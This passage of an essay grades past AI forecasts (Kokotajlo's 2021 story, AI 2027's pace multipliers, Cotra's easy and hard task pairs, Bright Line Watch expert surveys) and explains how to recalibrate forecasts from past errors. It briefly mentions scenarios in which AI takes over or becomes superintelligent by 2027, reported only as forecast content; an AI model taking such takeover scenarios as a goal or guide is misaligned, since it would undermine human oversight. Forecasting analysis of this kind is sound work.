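For 2023, Kokotajlo predicted "insane" hype, training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue to recover those costs within about a year. Collier went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023. Kokotajlo also wrote that self-driving cars did not seem to be coming soon. He still counts this in his favour, which is generous, since Waymo was already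 selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco that year.

His predictions for 2024 were the weakest of the three years. He expected the AI chip shortage to ease as new factories opened, but it got worse. He expected excitement about AI to fade and chatbot growth to slow, and neither happened. He also expected AI propaganda to become a major force in politics, and he told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he added that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. Under the four verdicts described earlier, the amount of hidden propaganda cannot be judged. The verdict is a miss for his later claim that by 2026 most people would stay within one of a few separately controlled parts of the internet.

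The grades for two of Kokotajlo's claims about 2024 depend heavily on the grader. He wrote that companies would not train anything "substantially bigger" than the year before, and the outside reader picked this as one of his most impressive successes. But when Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models, he agreed. Kokotajlo also wrote that the United States and China would be in a full-scale battle over chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which is full of praise for the essay, lists this as an error because the American export restrictions began in 2022. But Kokotajlo wrote only that the battle would be under way in 2024, and it was.

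The same part of the essay mentions "Harris' election", but Kamala Harris lost in 2024. The outside reader quotes the passage but extracts only a claim about vaccine campaigns. A strict grader would count the election as a miss, while one interested only in AI would leave it out.

For 2025, Kokotajlo expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run for longer before answering. This describes that year's reasoning models well. He was also right to expect AI agents, but he thought they would come from training on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he expected AI to play at expert level in 2025. An AI called Cicero already played Diplomacy well in 2022, and developers trained agents mostly on programming, mathematics and web research instead.

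He predicted that in 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful, hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, and economic growth wouldn't speed up. He thinks these predictions held up well, though he says he underestimated the number of users. He was wrong that playing video games with people would be an important feature. He says he should have done a rough calculation, which would have shown that processing the images is expensive and would bring in little extra money.

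This is an impressive record for a story from 2021, but it is hard to say how impressive, because Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop that aimed to produce such stories, and people still discuss his partly because it did well. He challenged critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Someone could start by checking the other stories from the workshop.

The graded years also cover only the least dramatic part of what he expected. In a later comment under the essay, he said that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that many readers who found the story plausible had not realised where it was heading.

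### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used a similar method in *AI 2027*, a story they published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at the leading American company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so by their own forecasts events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

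For this reason the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, grades the story mainly by its speed. Its "pace of progress" multiplier is 1 if the real world is keeping up with the story, 2 if it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. For a single quantity, the calculation works roughly like this:

1. Take the value when the story was published. In April 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion.
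2. Find a later value and count how long the real world took to reach it. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, six months later.
3. Count how long the story took to reach the same value. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, after two months.
4. Divide the story's time by the real time. Here 2 ÷ 6 gives a pace of about 0.33.

By the same arithmetic, Simon and Newell's chess prediction ran at 10 ÷ 39, or about 0.26.

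In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion in the story. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, were far behind. In the story, scores rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%.

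The 65% depends on how the project averages. It first combined the predictions within each category, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly keeping up with the predictions. The project prefers categories because it considers computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That is sensible, but the project would have done better to choose the method when the story came out.

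A multiplier can be turned into a new date:

new date = start + (date in the story − start) ÷ pace

The story starts in April 2025 (2025.25), and AI takes over programming about 1.75 years later, around the beginning of 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen near the end of 2027 (2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.65 = 2027.9). At 84%, it would happen in spring 2027. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the date by about seven months.

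One comparison also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The AI Futures Project reports that METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's April 2025 model in which AI takes over programming in March 2027. But the graph published with the story contained an error, and the project also reports that the pace was only 0.66 times that of the line on that graph. The 1.04 figure is the right one for judging the model, but what the public saw should be graded using 0.66, since forecasters could otherwise explain away a miss by finding a mistake in their own graph.

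By the summer of 2026 the overall estimate had risen to about 75%, which gives a date of about August 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. Part of the rise since February may come from changes in what the team measured rather than from faster progress. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow one for SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025.

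Another measure is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The team has lowered its estimate of that speed-up for early 2025, when the story begins. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start, which made progress look very slow even though AI had become more helpful during the year.

Some of the story's predictions can't be scored by how fast events are moving compared with the story. For mid-2026, it describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making the purchase of computing power a priority. As far as the AI Futures Project knows, nothing like this has happened, and it calls that section "more of a miss". The story also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the team estimated that the real lead was two months at most.

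An independent tracker follows 53 of the story's predictions. According to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), 14 were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, and ten were on track, which together make 51%. Another four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine were not yet testable. None of the tracker's six labels means "wrong", so the lowest possible rating is "behind". The tracker also found that risks seemed to arrive before the general abilities that were supposed to cause them. For example, an Anthropic model found thousands of unknown security flaws in software about a year before a model in the story could do the same.

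*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on reaching AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong: that open-source models would fade. The grader also lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

In November 2026 one measure, how much AI was speeding up progress, moved ahead of the AI 2027 story. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that comes five months later in the story. METR's figure is rough, and the other measures may still be behind.

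If METR is right, the AI Futures Project's model also badly underestimated progress on this measure, although the group is known for expecting very fast progress. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

### Sceptics, company leaders and radiologists

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He has graded it every January since and plans to continue until 2050. In many entries, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. For example, he thought that before 2048 nobody would build a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog.

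These entries are easy to grade, but they are wrong only if something happens sooner than predicted, so forecasting no change would give many of the same answers.

In a riskier prediction, he expected people to agree between 2023 and 2027 on the next big thing in AI after deep learning, and thought researchers were probably already working on it. He now says it was large language models, and that the key paper came out in 2017. The prediction was correct, although a strict judge might object that large language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

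Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, predicted in 2025 that no single AI system would be able to do more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year. He had drawn up the list for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judges the prediction correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks. The prediction was fairly safe, but it specified a number and a deadline. Marcus has also said that the technology behind today's agents will never do what companies promise. Events could disprove that claim but never confirm it, because it has no deadline.

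Company leaders were more hopeful about agents. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks for people, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport concludes a year later that none of this happened. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu. AI Forecast Ledger also grades Altman's prediction as a miss, although he said "may", so no outcome could have proved his exact words wrong. Weil's prediction was partly right, because OpenAI released an agent in July that could attempt such errands, but it was unreliable.

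*AI 2027*, published three months after Altman's statement, predicted the same year more accurately. In the story, companies advertise agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 but few people use them, while agents that write code begin to change the programming profession. The AI Futures Project judges this prediction correct. Newport, who is far more sceptical about AI, gives much the same account. He writes that programming agents were already impressive, but that nobody managed to build an equivalent for other kinds of work.

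In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he advised that we stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This increase is strong evidence against the advice but weaker evidence about the prediction. Training takes years, so most of the radiologists working in 2021 would have been there even if hospitals had accepted no new trainees after 2016.

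In the same talk Hinton said it might take ten years instead of five. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten-year deadline has now also passed. In August 2026 a report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed radiologists' work but not replaced them. The prediction was wrong if "do better than radiologists" means doing the whole job, as most people would understand it.

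| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Miss | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Miss | Still not true |
| Minsky: AI is substantially solved | "Within a generation" | Miss | People still disagree about what would count |
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Miss | Still not true of the whole job |
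| Brooks: people agree on AI's next big thing | 2023–2027 | Hit | |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | 2025 | Cannot be judged | Programming agents have spread widely |
| Weil: ChatGPT does errands in the real world | 2025 | Partial | |
| Marcus: no system does more than four of the tasks | 2025 | Hit | |

Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code are also misses under this rule. The table contains only a few famous predictions, and the two hits are much less ambitious than most of the misses, so it doesn't show that sceptics are better forecasters. When Todd compared whole groups, he found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

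Scoring a prediction only as right or wrong can also make a near miss look foolish. The AI commentator Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI solved one in September 2026. His prediction was wrong, but much closer than the researchers' median answer of about 2054.

### Pairs of easy and hard predictions

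Ajeya Cotra used a good method for learning more from a few predictions. In January 2026 she chose five kinds of task and wrote an easy and a hard version of each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easy version by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each hard one. If AI manages both versions of a task, progress in that area was probably faster than she expected, and if it manages neither, progress was probably slower.

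Cotra had reason to check herself closely. In the Planned Obsolescence post with the new predictions, she reported that she had overestimated almost every benchmark in the survey on 2025 and badly underestimated revenue. In August, in a post called "Hurtling through 2026" on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed the ten tasks:

| Area | Easy task (80%) | By 13 August | Hard task (20%) | By 13 August |
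|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play the new game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game lasting two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent one, lasting ten hours if text-only | Not done |
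| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the mathematics Olympiad in July, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions in mathematics. Cotra at first thought the hard prediction had come true too. Readers objected that AI might still not be able to explain such results well enough to write the paper without help. She decided AI had met the prediction "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. As worded, the prediction was still unresolved in August.

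The video pair was less useful. Cotra realised that the hardest part of making a ten-minute film may be making four coherent minutes, so AI might manage both at almost the same time. A pair works best when the hard task needs an ability that the easy one doesn't. The wedding is a better example because it involves weeks of negotiation with caterers, photographers and other businesses.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities could still be well calibrated. Suppose that by 31 December AI has done every easy task except the birthday party, and a judge accepts the mathematics paper but no other hard task. Four of the five 80% predictions and one of the five 20% predictions would then have come true, exactly as her probabilities imply, for a Brier score of 0.16. A yes-or-no question about the end of the year doesn't distinguish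 a success in March from one in December. Recording the date of each success would show both calibration and speed.

Ten predictions are also too few to say much about calibration. If the tasks were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly four successes on the easy tasks and one on the hard tasks only about 17% of the time.

Cotra graded the tasks herself with help from two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. One model's answer was that AI had probably organised such a party somewhere without anyone reporting it. Cotra sided with the other model but called the result unclear. Her posts also word one task differently. In January, AI had to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, but in August it had to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier. AI had done neither, so the verdict is the same, but the change could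 affect the verdict in December.

She adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A complete description of an Olympiad problem fits on one page, but the requirements for a wedding keep changing as guests cancel and caterers reply. Her ten tasks may therefore make AI progress seem faster than it is in ordinary work.

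## Using past errors to adjust expectations about AI

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A forecaster in her position will probably want to move the next predictions earlier. Recalibration, or adjusting new forecasts based on past errors, can make them much more accurate, but it can also make them worse if the past errors are few, share a cause or come from a period unlike the one ahead.

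### The procedure

1. Group past forecasts by subject and by how far ahead they looked. If there are enough, separate the types of forecaster too.
2. Measure each error in a suitable unit. For a score, subtract the forecast from the result. For a date, divide the actual wait by the predicted wait. For yes-or-no events, compare the average probability with the share that happened.
3. Use the typical error to shift new forecasts, and the spread of the errors to decide how wide new ranges should be.
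4. Find out what caused the largest errors.
5. Work out the correction from the older forecasts only, then apply it to the newer ones. If it doesn't improve their scores, drop it.
6. Publish the original forecast next to the corrected one.

Grouping errors by subject matters because opposite errors can cancel out. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. Someone who pooled the two subjects might find almost no average error and therefore adjust neither set of forecasts.

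The cause of a forecasting error matters because adjusting later forecasts up or down can't fix every kind of mistake. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, says that forecasters on Metaculus put a 7% chance on a senior military leader joining an election campaign or taking a civilian executive post in 2025 or 2026. A former vice admiral had already filed in January 2026 to run for Congress, and most of the forecasters had apparently not noticed. Searching the news before forecasting would help them avoid this kind of mistake, whereas raising all their later forecasts would not.

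### Correcting a date and a range

Suppose a forecaster has nine old predictions about software milestones. For each one, she divides the actual wait by the predicted wait and gets 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0. The middle value is 0.8, so a typical milestone took 80% of the time she had allowed. At the end of 2026 she predicts a new milestone for the end of 2031, five years away. The corrected wait is 5 × 0.8 = 4 years, which moves the date to the end of 2030.

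The same nine ratios also give a range. If the new prediction is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall below the smallest, in each of the eight gaps between them, or above the largest. There is therefore an 80% chance that it falls between the smallest (0.4) and the largest (2.0), which means a wait of two to ten years. The corrected forecast is the end of 2030, with an 80% range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2036. The one-year correction is small compared with this eight-year range.

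Todd uses a rule of thumb to make the same kind of correction to company leaders' predictions. When they say something will take "six months," it usually takes six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as predicted.

A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow can widen them. For each old range, she divides the distance from its midpoint to the answer by half the range's width. A result of 1 or less means the range contained the answer, and a result of 1.6 means the range needed to be 60% wider.

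Suppose a forecaster gave 80% ranges for 19 benchmark scores, and only 11 of the ranges contained the actual score. For each prediction, she divides the distance between the actual score and the midpoint of her range by the range's half-width. She sorts the 19 ratios and takes the 16th smallest, because the ratio for a new prediction has a 16 in 20 (80%) chance of being no larger. If the 16th ratio is 1.6, she multiplies the half-width of each new range by 1.6. A range of 60–80% has a midpoint of 70% and a half-width of 10 points, so it becomes 54–86%. If most of the old scores were above the midpoints, she should also move the range up.

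### Bright Line Watch's correction for pessimism

Bright Line Watch surveys hundreds of political scientists and sometimes asks them how likely various threats to American democracy are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares their forecasts for 69 such events with what happened, using an average of 254 answers per event. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%.

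Little fitted a flexible curve that converts the experts' median forecast into an estimated chance of the event. Subtracting 23 points from every forecast would have made the lowest ones negative and the highest ones, which were fairly accurate, too low. Thirteen of the 16 events with a median forecast above 75% happened, compared with only one of the 40 below 50%. The curve leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged and cuts the middle ones sharply. For example, it lowered the chance that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the chance that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by the end of June 2025 from 50% to 14%.

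Little measured accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the same as the Brier score:

| Forecast | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Someone who gave every event a 22% chance would also have scored about 0.17. The uncorrected median therefore did no better than a constant forecast at the base rate, although nobody knew the base rate in advance.

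The corrected score of 0.10 is probably too good, because Little tested the curve on the same 69 events he used to draw it. A harder test would fit the curve to the earlier surveys and apply it to the one from October 2024. That curve would probably have moved the October forecasts in the right direction but not far enough, since the experts were more pessimistic in that survey than on average. The steep middle part of the curve also depends on only about 13 events.

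The forecasts from November 2024 provide some new evidence. The Senate parliamentarian kept her job past June 2025, so the corrected forecast of 14% scores 0.02 and the original 50% scores 0.25. One event is very little evidence, but making the same comparison for the whole list would be a fair test.

It is also unclear whether the experts are pessimistic or overestimate the chance of any dramatic event, good or bad. Little could not check this, because the surveys had asked about only nine neutral events. The distinction doesn't matter for other bad events, since either correction would lower the forecast. But for a hopeful event, such as a new law to protect voting rights, correcting for pessimism would raise the forecast, while correcting for a bias toward dramatic events would lower it. Similarly, a forecaster who has been wrong about AI has to consider whether the error was about AI,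 technology, or change in general.

Pessimism also varied between groups. Specialists in American politics overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 points, less than any other group, and made the best forecasts. Experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy were only slightly more accurate than someone who always said 50%. A single correction for everyone will therefore be too large for some people and too small for others.

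In July 2026 Bright Line Watch applied the correction to six new questions. It gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the midterms. Metaculus forecasters gave 17%, and three AI systems gave 26–42%. The experts also gave an average chance of 27% that, if a candidate did refuse, the rightful winner would not be sworn in by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thinks this estimate is probably too high as well, but did not correct it because it had no past forecasts of that kind to learn from.

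A single past error is not enough reason to adjust a forecast either. Metaculus forecasters expected the experts to rate American democracy at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), the rating was 60 in late December, then fell to 56 after American forces captured the president of Venezuela on 3 January. The forecast was too low by ten points or six, depending on which rating is used. Metaculus forecasters expected a rating of 51 at the end of 2026, and it would be rash to raise that to 61 because of one earlier error.

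### Early arrivals are the first to be counted

Forecasts of AI milestones are harder to correct because many are still open. Suppose that someone forecasts ten milestones for 2028, and they arrive in 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030 and 2031. The average is exactly 2028, so the forecaster has no bias at all. But nobody can see this until 2031:

| At the end of | Milestones reached | Their average error | Average error of the rest |
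|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 2.3 years early | 1 year late |
| 2028 | 6 | 1.3 years early | 2 years late |
| 2030 | 9 | 0.3 years early | 3 years late |
| 2031 | 10 | None | |

At the end of 2026, the events in all three settled forecasts have happened earlier than predicted. If the forecaster subtracts 2.3 years from the dates of the other seven, they will fall in 2025, which has already passed. The correct adjustment would be to add a year.

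By the end of 2028 she can avoid the problem by using the median error for all ten milestones. She lists them in order, with the four that haven't happened at the end. The fifth and sixth both arrived in 2028, so the median error is zero, whatever happens to the last four. She can't do this at the end of 2026, because only three of the ten have arrived.

Probabilities allow an earlier check. If she had given each milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, she would have expected three to arrive by then, which matches what happened. If she had given each a 10% chance, she would have expected one. Three or more would then arrive only 7% of the time if the milestones were independent, so the three arrivals would be some evidence that her forecasts were too late.

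This bias is even stronger for yes-or-no questions. By the summer of 2026, 11 of the 37 threats to democracy that Bright Line Watch tracks on Metaculus for 2025–2026 had occurred. Metaculus can't settle one of these questions as "no" before the period ends unless the event becomes impossible, and every question settled so far had settled as "yes". Someone who graded only those questions would conclude that forecasters should have said 100% every time.

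Researchers in one survey expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054, 28 years later than it did. This large error is worth learning from, but by 2026 a forecast of 2054 could be proved wrong only if the event came early. A fair correction also has to include the survey's other milestones, many of which may still be open. Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because the score can be higher or lower than expected.

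### Why twenty questions can count as two

Twenty benchmark forecasts that were all too low look like strong evidence that forecasters are too cautious. But if one unexpected improvement in language models raised all twenty scores, the forecasters made something closer to one mistake. A formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative about the average error:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

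Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for n independent errors is 1/n of the variance of a single error. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1) × r.

For 20 questions with r = 0.5, the effective number is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2 here.

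Suppose the forecasts were too low by 8 points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2.2 points, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap. With an effective number of 1.9 independent errors, the standard error is 7.2 points, and luck could easily explain the gap.

A cautious forecaster might apply only part of the correction, such as the fraction m ÷ (m + 5), where m is the effective number of independent questions. The 5 is a matter of judgment, and a forecaster who distrusts the old record should use a larger number. If the full correction is 8 points, twenty independent questions would justify 80% of it, or 6.4 points. If the twenty questions count as only 1.9 independent questions, they would justify 28%, or about 2 points.

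Nobody knows the right value of r for AI forecasts. In its analysis of the survey on 2025, Epoch AI finds that scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated and suggests that they may reflect one underlying capability. This makes a high r plausible, though it doesn't prove that forecasters' errors are equally correlated. Little likewise thinks his political outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which makes it hard to calculate a confidence interval. Even if r were only 0.1, his 69 events would count as about nine independent ones.

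Spreading questions over several years works better than asking more of them at once. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years, fifty questions in one year count as about two independent questions, while ten questions a year for five years count as about nine. One year of results also isn't enough to estimate the correlation, because a surprise shared by all of that year's questions looks the same as a lasting bias.

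### When the pace of progress changes

Anyone who uses past errors to correct a forecast assumes that the future will resemble the period that produced those errors, but the pace of AI progress may change. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of what AI models can do. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, although the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

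Suppose that in April 2024 someone had extended the old trend for two years. They would have predicted a rise of 16 points, but at the new pace the index would rise by 30, so the forecast would be 14 points too low. In April 2026 they have to make another two-year forecast:

- If they extend the old trend and add 14 points for the past error, they predict 30. This is right if the new pace lasts, but 14 points too high if progress returns to the old pace.
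- If they switch to the new trend and then also add 14 points, they predict 44. They have corrected the same mistake twice.

Readers can easily adjust a published AI forecast for an error the forecaster has already fixed, because good forecasters change their methods. Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, so a reader who raises Todd's later forecasts because his earlier ones were too low may be correcting an error he no longer makes.

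Considering several possible rates of progress, and giving each a probability, is safer than relying on one. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, a 20% chance that it slows to 8 and a 20% chance that it speeds up to 22, the expected rise over two years is still 30 points, but the plausible range is 16 to 44.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a good way to test whether the pace of progress has changed. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Then they added one more data point and repeated the test. They judged each curve on results it had not been fitted to, so matching past data closely was not enough for a curve to score well.

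Three of the four measures had sped up. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until that September.

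Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. There were few early data for it, so the test might have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. A correction based on mathematics scores could therefore be too large for forecasts about legal advice, for example.

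The AI Futures Project's own revisions show how quickly a correction can go out of date. In February 2026 it estimated that the real world was moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which suggested expecting the rest of the scenario's events later. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that a new model had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one.

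In August the team added other measures, because time horizons have what Lifland and colleagues call "huge weaknesses". One is that nobody knows how long a time horizon must be to automate programming. By November Lifland and colleagues all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

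These revisions don't prove the February correction was wrong, because the date it implied for AI taking over programming is still in the future. But anyone who treated 65% as a fixed property of the group's forecasts would have missed the change in pace. The November forecast could go out of date just as fast, since it relies heavily on one rough estimate of how much AI is speeding up research.

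### From benchmarks to jobs and growth

Even a good correction for benchmark scores may not apply to jobs or economic growth. In the survey on 2025, the companies' revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was 0.6%, compared with a forecast of 2%. Multiplying every forecast by 1.9 would have raised the second one to 3.8%, making it less accurate. Epoch AI thinks people forecast social effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

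Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to separate forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

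*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to two transformative technologies, electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks may have accurately predicted, or even overestimated, its performance on most people's daily work.

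Williams (2026) makes the best reply to this kind of scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, although he is broadly sympathetic to it. He argues that the sceptics' strongest arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, so AI could still automate AI research, surpass people and transform society, but more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect. He adds that the enthusiasts have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics, so sceptics have to take seriously the possibility that the enthusiasts are right about the rest.

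The reply is even stronger for AI research itself. A company that builds AI can use it in its own laboratory without waiting for patients, regulators or customers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that AI has begun to speed up this research. If the research keeps speeding up, better AI might also help shorten delays elsewhere, for example by simulating part of a drug trial.

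The record of past forecasts can't settle this disagreement. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment so far, but AI couldn't do most of any job during those years. Their success is weak evidence about a time when it can. On the other side, METR's estimate is of how fast AI's abilities are improving, so it is not evidence that hospitals or banks will change quickly.

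For now, forecasters should use past benchmark errors to correct benchmark forecasts and past employment errors to correct employment forecasts. They should also make their ranges for employment wider than the stable past record suggests. In time, they could measure the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and employment falling. For each of a dozen tasks, such as translating contracts or reading scans, they could record when AI first did it reliably in tests, when a tenth of employers used AI for it, and when the number of people paid to do it had fallen by a tenth. If the delays for the first few tasks were getting shorter, that would support the enthusiasts. Forecasters would have to include tasks where nothing had changed yet, or they would again count only those that changed early.

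### Predictions that change what happens

A prediction can affect the event it describes, which none of these corrections takes into account. Véliz argues that technology executives who predict the future are usually seeking power or selling a product. If people believe a product will soon be indispensable, they buy it, and the prediction comes true. An executive can also gain power by frightening people about a danger he is creating and promising to control it. Véliz compares believing such predictions uncritically to "obeying in advance". She points out that smart glasses have failed before because people didn't want them, and says people can make them fail again.

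Véliz is right that a forecaster's interests matter, and the effect on AI may be large. Investors who expect AI to automate programming by 2028 will pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring the date forward. But a forecaster with a motive can still be accurate. In Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted what happened more accurately than superforecasters or the public, so people who had ignored the leaders because of their interests would have been more surprised by the outcome. The leaders may have been accurate partly because they could make their predictions come true, so the result doesn't refute Véliz.

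A record can help separate foresight from influence if it includes what each forecaster stands to gain and how much control they have over the event. The head of an AI company largely controls when its next model comes out, but not how many accountants the country employs. Leaders who are accurate only about things they control are mostly reporting their plans, while those who are equally accurate about events they don't control probably know something that others don't.

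For small events, an experiment could directly measure how publishing a prediction affects the outcome. A forecaster could predict the sales of 40 new products, publish 20 of the predictions, chosen at random, and release only hashes of the others. If the published predictions came true more often, publishing them probably helped make them come true. This wouldn't work for a prediction about AI as a whole, because there is only one world and so no comparison group.

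A warning may not come true because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and companies and governments spent years repairing them. Few serious failures followed. Recording that warning simply as a miss would teach people to ignore the next one. Some of the bad events whose likelihood Bright Line Watch's experts overestimated may also have failed to happen because people resisted them, though we can't tell from the surveys how many.

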